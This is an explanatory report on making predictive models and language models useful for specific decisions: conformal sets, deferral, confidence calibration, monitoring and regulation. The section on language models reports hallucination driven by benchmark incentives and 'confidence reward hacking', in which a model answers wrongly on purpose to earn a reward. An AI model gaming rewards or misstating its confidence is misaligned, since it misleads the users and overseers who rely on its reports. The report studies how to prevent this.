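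Like importance weighting in general, the weighted guarantee requires pure covariate shift, accurate weights and overlapping populations. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar correction for label shift. The weights must also account for any effect of the decision-maker's actions on the cases it sees. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies estimating such weights as a bottleneck for earlier methods when actions can combine in many ways.

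When source cases of some kind are scarce, the weighted method gives very large sets. In the earlier example with only 10 emergency patients among the provider's 1,000 records, each of the 10 had a weight of 70. The method also gives the new patient a weight and treats that patient's score as infinitely high. A new emergency patient's weight is 70 out of a total of 1,070, or 6.5%. A 95% set can leave out at most 5% of the total weight, so it must include every possible outcome, and the hospital learns that the data cannot support a narrower answer.

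*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a limit on lost coverage that holds for any kind of shift. If no event's probability differs by more than ρ between the two populations, coverage falls by at most ρ. Suppose the hospitals' model was right for the provider's patients, but 15% of low-scoring patients are ill at the hospitals instead of 5%. If 60% of patients score low, ρ is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, and a 95% set would still contain the truth at least 89% of the time. But the extra failures could all be missed cases, and the hospitals cannot measure ρ without local outcomes.

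### Sending cases to a person

A decision-maker can also *defer*, by sending a case to a specialist or keeping their previous procedure. Simeone treats deferral as another action, whose loss is either a fixed value or the loss from the decision that eventually follows.

Suppose Hospital A can refer patients to a specialist, who misses 5% of ill patients and needlessly treats 10% of healthy ones. Each referral adds a loss of 0.6 for the specialist's time. Referring a patient with risk p therefore has an expected loss of 0.6 + 0.05 × 9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.7 + 0.35p. Referral is the best action for risks between about 8% and 22%.

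The model's predictions of 5% and 30% are both outside that range, so a hospital that trusted them would refer nobody. But the patients scored at 5% have a true risk of 15%, and referral would be best for them. Deferring only when the model is uncertain misses the errors it makes with confidence.

Allowing for error in the predictions helps. Suppose the hospital knows that each prediction could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. The table shows the highest expected loss per patient given errors of up to that size.

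| | Leave untreated | Treat | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 5%, actual 0–15% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Predicted 30%, actual 20–40% | 3.60 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A hospital that minimises this loss refers the 600 and treats the 400. Its total loss is about 730, compared with 1,090 for trusting the model and 790 for treating everyone. If the predictions had been right, the same policy would have lost about 710, compared with 550 for trusting the model. The policy is therefore better than trusting the model if the hospital thinks the chance that the model is wrong in this way is more than about 31%.

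These figures depend on the specialist's error rates. The hospital should measure those rates on the kinds of patients it plans to refer, because those patients may be harder to diagnose than most. The loss from the specialist's time may also rise if 600 referrals lead to a queue. An advantage of using the old procedure as a fallback is that the hospital can estimate that procedure's loss from its own records, without relying on the model.

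### Excessive caution and hidden failures

Critics of worst-case rules object that the worst case is often implausible. The loss of 1,750 in the first example requires every ill patient to be in the group that the model considers safer. If the hospital is confident that the high-scoring group is at least as sick as the other, the worst-case loss from trusting the model falls to 1,150, which is still more than the 850 from treating everyone. Trusting the model is better whenever fewer than 10% of the low-scoring group are ill, so the hospital could follow up a random sample of that group to estimate that rate instead of assuming the worst. A buyer with influence over the provider can ask for decision calibration, which removes the need to plan for the worst case.

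Prediction sets have a different weakness, in that their guarantee holds only on average across patients. Sets with 95% coverage could contain the truth for 99% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the population, but for only 59% of the rest. The problem is worse for rare outcomes. If 3% of patients have sepsis, giving every patient a set containing only "no sepsis" achieves 97% coverage but misses every case of sepsis.

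The provider can instead guarantee coverage within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* notes that its theory extends to this case. It leaves to future work coverage for each true outcome, which would address the sepsis problem. Nobody can offer useful coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for inputs that vary continuously, intervals with that coverage would have to be infinitely long on average.

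*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. Without this requirement, a policy can be safe on average but unsafe for the patients it sends to surgery, if safer decisions for other patients make up for the failures. Meeting the requirement is difficult because the prediction sets determine who has surgery, so changing the sets to protect surgical patients also changes which patients those are. The method uses a separate cutoff for each action. In tests on two real datasets, it reduced failures within each action while keeping utility competitive.

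The stronger guarantee can again make decisions more cautious. If a specialised treatment works well only for a small group of easily recognised patients, the method may give the default treatment to some who would have benefited from the specialised one, because it cannot certify the specialised treatment for patients near the boundary.

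## Assuring users of a language model

The models discussed so far return a probability for each outcome. A language model returns text, such as an answer to a question or a summary of a contract. Its provider first trains it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that people rate highly or that pass a program's check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. None of these training losses depends on how much an error would harm a particular user, or on how much that user would lose by waiting for an answer or getting none.

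The earlier methods still apply if the outcome to predict is whether an answer is right for the user's purpose. The model's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to the answer being right. If the confidence is calibrated, the user can rely on it to decide whether to use the answer, discard it or have someone check it.

### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often give a specific answer when they have little basis for one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of the problem to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Even a model with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers this way. Developers use such scores to choose and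 tune models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

The proposed remedy is to state a *confidence target*, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. The target is therefore the user's threshold, which is 75% for someone who considers giving a wrong answer three times as bad as withholding a right one. The table shows what a model should do when it is 60% sure.

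| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 |

The model should answer the user with a target of 0.5 and abstain for the user with a target of 0.75. The second user would lose 0.6 points on each question like this if the model always answered, and the first would lose 0.2 if it always abstained.

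Delay can change the best choice again. Suppose a colleague can check an answer, but the delay loses the user 0.3 points, and the user then keeps the answer only if it is right. Like referral to a specialist, checking is best at intermediate confidence. The range is 30% to 70% for the first user and 30% to 90% for the second, so both should have the 60% answer checked.

Accuracy can also mislead a buyer who is comparing models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

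The same article tests a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models from 2025. Each model answers each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the effect on accuracy and on the average score with a penalty of 1.

| | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score, no check | Score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
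| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check made every model look less accurate but better for a user with a 50% target, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out.

The questions in that test did not include the scoring rule. When the researchers added it to each question, the models abstained more at higher targets, but not enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that without the check, all four models had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9. On these questions, a user with a target of 75% or 90% would have done better to discard every answer. Telling a model the target helps only if its confidence is accurate, and the article notes that people rarely state a target.

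### Four sources of confidence

A provider or user can obtain a confidence in several ways.

- *Token probabilities* are the probabilities that the network gives to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer.
- *Stated confidence* is a number that the model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. It is available even when the user has no access to the network itself.
- *Agreement* is the share of repeated answers to a question that match. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) puts the extra computing at about ten times that of a single answer.
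- A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right. Building one takes labelled answers and access to the network's internals, so usually only the provider can do it.

Token probabilities are well calibrated after next-word training. This training uses log loss, so if multiplying the probabilities of some texts by a constant would bring them closer to their real frequencies, training can lower the loss by doing so. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A calibrated model can still make errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after next-word training alone.

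Token probabilities are less useful when a model reasons at length before answering. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model usually settles on its answer during the reasoning. The words of the answer then have a probability close to 1 given what the model has already written, whether or not the answer is true.

Models differ greatly in how accurate their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and measured the squared error of their stated confidence. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini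 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest error, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, at 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an error of 0.105.

Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. That alone does not show that they were badly calibrated, because a calibrated model that was always 50% sure would score 0.25. Flash-Lite scored worse than 0.25 and was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5, which scored 0.141 at low effort and about 0.12 at the two higher settings.

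A model's stated confidence can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that slightly different prompts produced barely correlated confidence scores in tests of five small Qwen2.5 models. A user who changes the prompt may therefore need to test the model's calibration again.

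Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than agreement, but only because it clustered near the models' overall accuracy. Agreement was about twice as good at separating questions by their chance of a right answer, so a user may prefer it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and always states 60% confidence. Agreement assigns 100% to 50 of the answers, 45 of them right, and 60% to the other 50, 15 of them right.

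| | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total score for a user with a 50% target | 20 | 20 |
| Total score for a user with a 75% target | 0 | 30 |
| The same two users after recalibration | 20 and 0 | 40 and 30 |

The signal with the worse calibration error is at least as good for both users. Recalibration improves it further because the first user then discards the half that is right only 30% of the time.

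Probes have given mixed results. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with stated confidence for a model that forecasts events. The two ranked forecasts about equally well, but the probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts stated at 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% only 44%. A user with a 75% target who trusted the stated 75% would have lost an average of 1.24 points per forecast (0.44 − 0.56 × 3 = −1.24). The probe also stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on two unfamiliar news sources. But a probe that Damani and colleagues built for factual questions did badly on unfamiliar tasks, with an error of 0.38.

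### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning often makes overconfidence worse because the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani and colleagues change the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and if y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

y − (q − y)²

The second part is squared error, a proper loss. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to:

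p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. That maximum is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that is 60% sure gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

Many similar rewards fail. If the reward were only the squared-error part, a model that honestly stated 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Combining correctness with log loss has the same flaw, because honestly stating 60% earns about −0.07 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and shows that it can happen on practical datasets.

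Tan and colleagues also show that, apart from constants, every reward that gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose or misstate its confidence is a weighted mixture of the scores for different confidence targets. Damani and colleagues' reward has weights 2(1 − t). These weights offset the large penalties at high targets and so give the equal weighting of thresholds described earlier for squared error. A provider could put more weight on high targets if errors would be serious for most of its users. In the experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models.

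Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not always determine the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six datasets it had not been trained on.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks: calibration error |
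|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error equalled its error rate on both kinds of task, as it would if the model always stated 100% confidence. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty first was much less effective, leaving a calibration error of 0.34. On maths problems, the new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

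The remaining error on unfamiliar tasks is large. For a user with a 75% target, an answer scores 1 point if right and −3 if wrong, a difference of 4. By the earlier bound, this user could gain at most 2 × 0.03 × 4 = 0.24 points per question on HotpotQA by adjusting the confidence first, but up to 1.68 points on unfamiliar tasks, which is more than a right answer scores. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

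Later work has built on this approach. *CALIBER* (2026) trains two separate confidences. The first, given before the reasoning, estimates whether the model can solve the question at all, which could help a user decide whether to wait for the answer. The second, given after the reasoning, concerns the particular answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states in the middle of its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to spread probability over several answers.

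Language models' stated confidence is still less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT. One of its measures is the average confidence that the model stated for the most common of several answers. Fine-tuning reduced this measure's calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar tasks and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. A user whose questions differ from the training questions should therefore expect about twice the error that the provider measured, and possibly more.

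### Why a benchmark score is weak assurance

A benchmark score is an average over somebody else's tasks. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* models how that average changes when an organisation has a different mix of tasks. Let b be each task's share of the benchmark and d its share of the organisation's work. The average loss is higher in use than on the benchmark exactly when the ratio d/b tends to be higher for tasks with higher loss. This is importance weighting applied to tasks instead of patients. Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of summaries and 20% of contract reviews. Its error rate would be 2.9% on a benchmark with nine summaries for every contract review, but 12.4% at a law firm where 60% of the work is contract review and the rest is summaries.

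Even on the right tasks, an average can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, their scores fell to an average of 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

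These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Error rates might therefore be far lower for users who work only with text and higher for those who need a model to read charts.

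A score of 97% could mean that the model has a 3% chance of failing on each question, or that it always fails on 3% of questions and never on the rest. Repeating a question and comparing the answers would catch most errors in the first case but none in the second, because the wrong answers would agree. A user can find these consistent errors by testing the model on a random sample of their own tasks. If 300 tasks produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, a penalty of 9 points per error would average 0.09 points per task.

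### Long answers, disputed answers and long tasks

So far, each answer has been either right or wrong. A biography or a legal memo contains many statements, and Kalai and colleagues suggest counting the whole text as an error if any statement is false. If each of 20 statements has an independent 98% chance of being true, the text has a 67% chance of containing no errors. But this rule counts a wrong middle name the same as a wrong criminal conviction, which does much more harm. A user who can list the serious kinds of error could ask for a separate confidence for each.

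People may also disagree about whether an answer is right. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobiles that would be right for another user. A provider can calibrate a model only to a particular standard of correctness. If 80% of answers meet the provider's standard but only 60% meet a stricter user's, a calibrated confidence of 80% will be too high for that user.

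Providers often use another language model to judge long answers because human judges are slow and expensive. Training then rewards confidence that matches the judge's verdicts. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the judge accepts all of these and a quarter of the wrong ones. It then accepts 70% of answers, so the trained model's confidence will average 70%. A user with a target of two-thirds might use all of these answers and lose an average of 0.2 points on each. If people label a random sample, the provider can measure the judge's error rates and correct for them as in adjusted classify and count. The corrected estimate of the share of right answers is (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 60%. The correction fails if training teaches the model to write wrong answers that the judge is more likely to accept.

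Errors can build up when a model carries out a task in many steps, such as finding documents, extracting figures and filing a report. With 20 steps and a 97% chance of success at each, the whole task succeeds 54% of the time if failures are independent. The rate could be as high as 97% if failures happen together on the same tasks, or as low as 40% if they never do. Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't show which rate applies, so the user needs a separate confidence for the whole task. These figures assume nobody corrects mistakes along the way. A user can limit the damage by requiring a check before any step that is hard to reverse, such as making a payment.

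## Stating the assurance and keeping it valid after deployment

An audit result applies only to the decision, patients and model version that the audit covered, so a written assurance has to name them. It also has to give the measured loss with its uncertainty, specify which changes are allowed, and list the events that would end the assurance.

### A statement for Hospital A

Suppose the provider has corrected Hospital A's model for age. It now predicts a risk of 0% for the 30% of patients who are under 50 and a risk of 30% for everyone else. The hospital has audited this version on 1,000 new patients. The two could then agree on this statement:

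1. *Decision.* The hospital either treats a patient or does not. A missed case has a loss of 9 and a needless treatment has a loss of 1. The hospital treats every patient with a predicted risk of at least 10%.
2. *Outcome.* A patient is a case if a culture of a sample taken at admission shows the disease. The result takes up to 30 days.
3. *Population and version.* The statement covers version 2.1 of the model, which scores each adult once, at admission to Hospital A. The audit covered adults admitted in January 2026.
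4. *Measured loss.* The average loss was 0.49 per patient, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.52. The predictions implied 0.49, and treating everyone would have lost 0.79. None of the 300 untreated patients had the disease, but the true rate among such patients could be as high as 1%, which would add 0.03 to the loss.
5. *Assumptions.* The mix of ages may change. The risk at a given age may not, and nor may the way the hospital records its data.
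6. *Lapse.* The statement lapses on 31 March 2027. It lapses earlier if the provider changes the model, if the hospital changes the treatment or its losses, or if predicted and actual loss differ by more than 0.05 per patient in any month.

| What goes wrong | Clause that fails |
|---|---|
| A new treatment has side effects, so a needless treatment now has a loss of 3 | 1 |
| The laboratory switches to a less sensitive culture | 2 |
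| The hospital starts scoring outpatients, or the provider installs version 2.2 | 3 |
| The provider used some of the 1,000 audited patients to correct the model | 4 |
| A new strain makes younger patients ill, although their records look the same | 5 |
| Nobody compares predicted and actual loss | 6 |

A provider with many buyers can write the first clause more broadly, for example to cover every choice between two actions with a threshold between 5% and 25%. The fourth clause would then give the largest error found for any decision in that range. Each buyer has to multiply that error by the size of its own losses.

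### Comparing predicted and actual loss

Monitoring software often raises an alarm when the mix of inputs changes. Two possible changes at Hospital A show that such an alarm does not measure loss.

| | Input alarm | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Loss from treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | No | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Share of patients aged 50 or over rises from 70% to 80% | Yes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
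| Risk for patients under 50 rises from 0% to 12% | No | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The first change triggers the alarm, but the model is still right. The second leaves the inputs unchanged but makes the model worse than having no model. The actual loss rises in both cases, so the hospital should compare it with the loss that the predictions implied for the same patients.

The hospital has to wait for outcomes before it can do this. If it admits 1,000 patients a month and the younger patients' risk rises on 1 March, it will not have all of March's results until the end of April. By then it will have missed about 72 cases. More frequent checks would shorten the delay. An input alarm can also prompt the hospital to look for faults in the data and speed up the cultures. A bank with five-year loans has to rely on earlier signs, such as payments missed in the first six months, but these signs may not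 predict default in the same way once the economy changes.

As in the audit, the hospital must also take cultures from untreated patients, or from a random sample of them.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. With 1,000 patients a month and a sound model, predicted and actual loss will differ by less than about 0.024 in 95% of months. A hospital that used 0.024 as its alarm limit would have at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Raising the limit to 0.035 would reduce that to about 5%. The limit of 0.05 in the statement is higher because a smaller gap would hardly matter to the hospital.

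What the hospital does next should depend on whether the model can still beat the simplest alternative:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Predicted and actual loss agree to within 0.05, and the model does better than treating everyone | Keep using it |
| They differ by more, but a recalibrated version would do better than treating everyone | Recalibrate, then test on new patients |
| Even a recalibrated version would do no better than treating everyone | Treat everyone, and ask the provider to retrain the model |
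| The model has caused an unexpected serious harm, or its inputs are faulty | Stop using it until someone finds the cause |

If the younger patients' risk had risen only to 5%, the actual loss would be about 0.63, compared with 0.78 for treating everyone. Recalibration would correct the predicted loss but would not change whom the hospital treats. At 12%, recalibration puts the younger patients above the threshold, so the hospital treats everyone and the model no longer helps.

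### Predictions that change outcomes

Treatment at Hospital A cannot change the result of a culture taken at admission. But many models predict an event that treatment might prevent, and for these models, comparing predicted and actual loss can be badly misleading. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) gives the example of schools that use predictions to find pupils at risk of not graduating. If the schools' help works, those pupils graduate and the predictions look inaccurate.

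Suppose a ward has 200 high-risk patients, 40% of whom will deteriorate without treatment. Treatment prevents three-quarters of these deteriorations. The hospital assigns a loss of 9 to each deterioration and 1 to each treatment, so treating a patient with untreated risk p is worthwhile when 0.75 × 9 × p exceeds 1, or when p exceeds about 15%.

| | No alert | Alert in use | After retraining on the new data |
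|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | | 40% | 10% |
| Hospital treats the 200 | No | Yes | No |
| Patients who deteriorate | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Total loss | 720 | 380 | 720 |

The alert nearly halves the loss. But only 10% of the flagged patients deteriorate, so an analyst who expected 40% would conclude that the model overestimates the risk fourfold. If the provider retrained or recalibrated the model on these records, it would predict 10%, which is below the threshold. The hospital would stop treating these patients, and 60 more of them would deteriorate. The next retraining would restore the 40% prediction, and the cycle would start again.

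Repeated retraining can also settle on a bad decision rule. Suppose pupils in some group have a 70% chance of graduating with extra tuition and 30% without it, and a school gives tuition only to pupils whose predicted chance is at least 50%. If the first model predicts 30%, the school gives them no tuition and 30% graduate, so the retrained model predicts 30% again. The model is perfectly calibrated and would pass every monthly check, although the school could have more than doubled the graduation rate by giving tuition. Kim and Perdomo call a decision rule that retraining leaves unchanged *performatively stable*, and they cite a proof that such a rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

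To avoid both problems, the hospital needs to know what would have happened under the other action. It should at least record who received treatment, so that nobody mistakes a prevented event for a false alarm. Comparing treated patients with flagged patients who went untreated is unreliable, because clinicians probably chose not to treat those who looked well.

Randomly silencing some alerts gives a fair comparison, but if the hospital did this for 10 of the 200 patients, about three more of them would deteriorate, and it might reasonably refuse. Randomising only patients close to the threshold would do less harm, since the two actions have almost the same expected loss there, but the hospital would learn little about the patients at highest risk.

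### Omniprediction when actions affect outcomes

Kim and Perdomo solve this by predicting the outcome separately for each action. Let p(x, a) be the predicted probability of the outcome if a person with inputs x receives action a. For the ward's high-risk patients, the model would predict a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. The hospital would expect a loss of 3.6 from leaving a patient untreated and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from treating them, so it would treat them. A hospital short of beds might assign a loss of 4 to each treatment. Its expected loss from treating would then be 4.9, so it would leave the patient untreated. Once the alert is in use, 10% of treated patients deteriorate, as predicted, so monitoring works again.

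A *performative omnipredictor* does this for a whole class of losses L and a comparison class of decision rules C. If a_ℓ(x) is the best response to the predictions, then for every loss ℓ in L:

E[ℓ(x, a_ℓ(x), y)] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(x, c(x), y)] + ε

This has the same form as ordinary omniprediction, except that the outcomes y differ between the two sides. The outcomes on the left result from the decision-maker using the best response, and those on the right result from it using the rule c. The losses in L can have opposite aims. For example, one school might want accurate forecasts of who will graduate, and another might want as many pupils as possible to graduate, whatever the forecasts.

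The proof follows the same steps as the one for ordinary omniprediction. Predicted and actual loss must now agree for the outcomes that each rule in C, and the best response to each loss in L, would bring about. The provider can achieve this by repeatedly finding and correcting disagreements, as it does for multicalibration.

An ordinary regression on the inputs and actions might not be enough. Kim and Perdomo describe a case with two kinds of people and two possible actions, where each action helps one kind and harms the other. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% with the right action and 20% with the wrong one. Averaged over both kinds of people, neither action looks better. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects for the person and the action therefore predicts 50% for everyone under both actions, so it can't help choose between them.

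The guarantee covers any bounded losses, however complicated the true probabilities are. It does depend on several other assumptions:

- The mix of people does not respond to the decisions. A borrower who closes an account to get a better credit score would break this assumption. The method can handle outside changes in the mix if the provider declares the possible weights in advance.
- Each person's outcome depends only on their own inputs and the action they receive. This fails if treating one patient takes the last bed from another.
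- The provider has data from a trial that assigned actions at random. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from ordinary records to future work.
- The outcome is yes or no.

A randomised trial is probably the hardest requirement to satisfy. A provider that sells a sepsis alert has millions of patient records, but a clinician chose the treatment in almost all of them.

### What regulators and accreditors ask for

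The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure any inputs they control are relevant and representative. They must suspend use if they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights.

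These duties overlap with much of Hospital A's statement, but the Act does not require anyone to measure the deployer's loss. A provider could report the area under the ROC curve, which does not show whether a hospital's threshold is right.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, employment and education, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs a diagnostic model in 2027 and keeps the same design might therefore never come under these rules.

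In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes advice on validating a device's performance and an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the draft also recommends how manufacturers should describe their plans for monitoring performance after sale. The recommendations are not binding. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

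A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA, describing future changes to a model and how it will test them. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that a plan includes performance requirements for the changes, and labelling or notification requirements. An authorised update can still change a hospital's loss. If version 2.2 improves accuracy overall but raises the predictions for younger patients above 10%, Hospital A will start treating people who are not ill. The hospital's statement should therefore lapse with any new version, including one the FDA has authorised in advance.

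*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* contains the most direct request for local evidence. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US health care organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, published it in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to ask whether a vendor will tune or validate its tool on a sample representative of where they will use it. Hospitals should check that the tool has been tuned or tested on local data, then monitor outcomes relevant to its use. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than administrative ones. The guidance also recommends a channel for vendors to tell hospitals about updates that might call for an extra check.

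Hospitals have a lot of freedom in how they follow this advice. In its announcement, CHAI (2025) says that local validation can be "flexibly interpreted" to suit each organisation's context. Slides from CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) are more specific. They recommend a silent evaluation before launch and regular audits to decide whether to keep, refine or retire a system. They also recommend clear criteria for retiring a system, but do not suggest any.

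In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work, and in July Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) became the first health system to earn it. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists monitoring and validation among the certification's five areas, but notes that the program does not certify individual products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it also does not evaluate whether a use is appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore have a good process for checking its models and still use one with the wrong threshold.

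| | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of general performance | Evidence about the user's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, on measures the provider states | Monitoring, but no measurement of loss |
| FDA draft guidance | Nonbinding | Validation of the device and a monitoring plan | None on the buyer's losses |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary | The vendor's own testing | Tests on local data and outcomes relevant to the use |
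| Joint Commission certification | Voluntary | None for individual products | A review of the hospital's process |

*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research in which 61% of US hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had used their own data to check for bias. It also notes that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that a small hospital may have neither the staff nor the money for an independent audit. Such a hospital could ask the provider to do the local checks as a condition of purchase. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance recommends deciding during contract negotiations who will monitor a tool. That is also when a hospital can most easily insist that the provider report the loss for the hospital's own decision as well as the model's accuracy.
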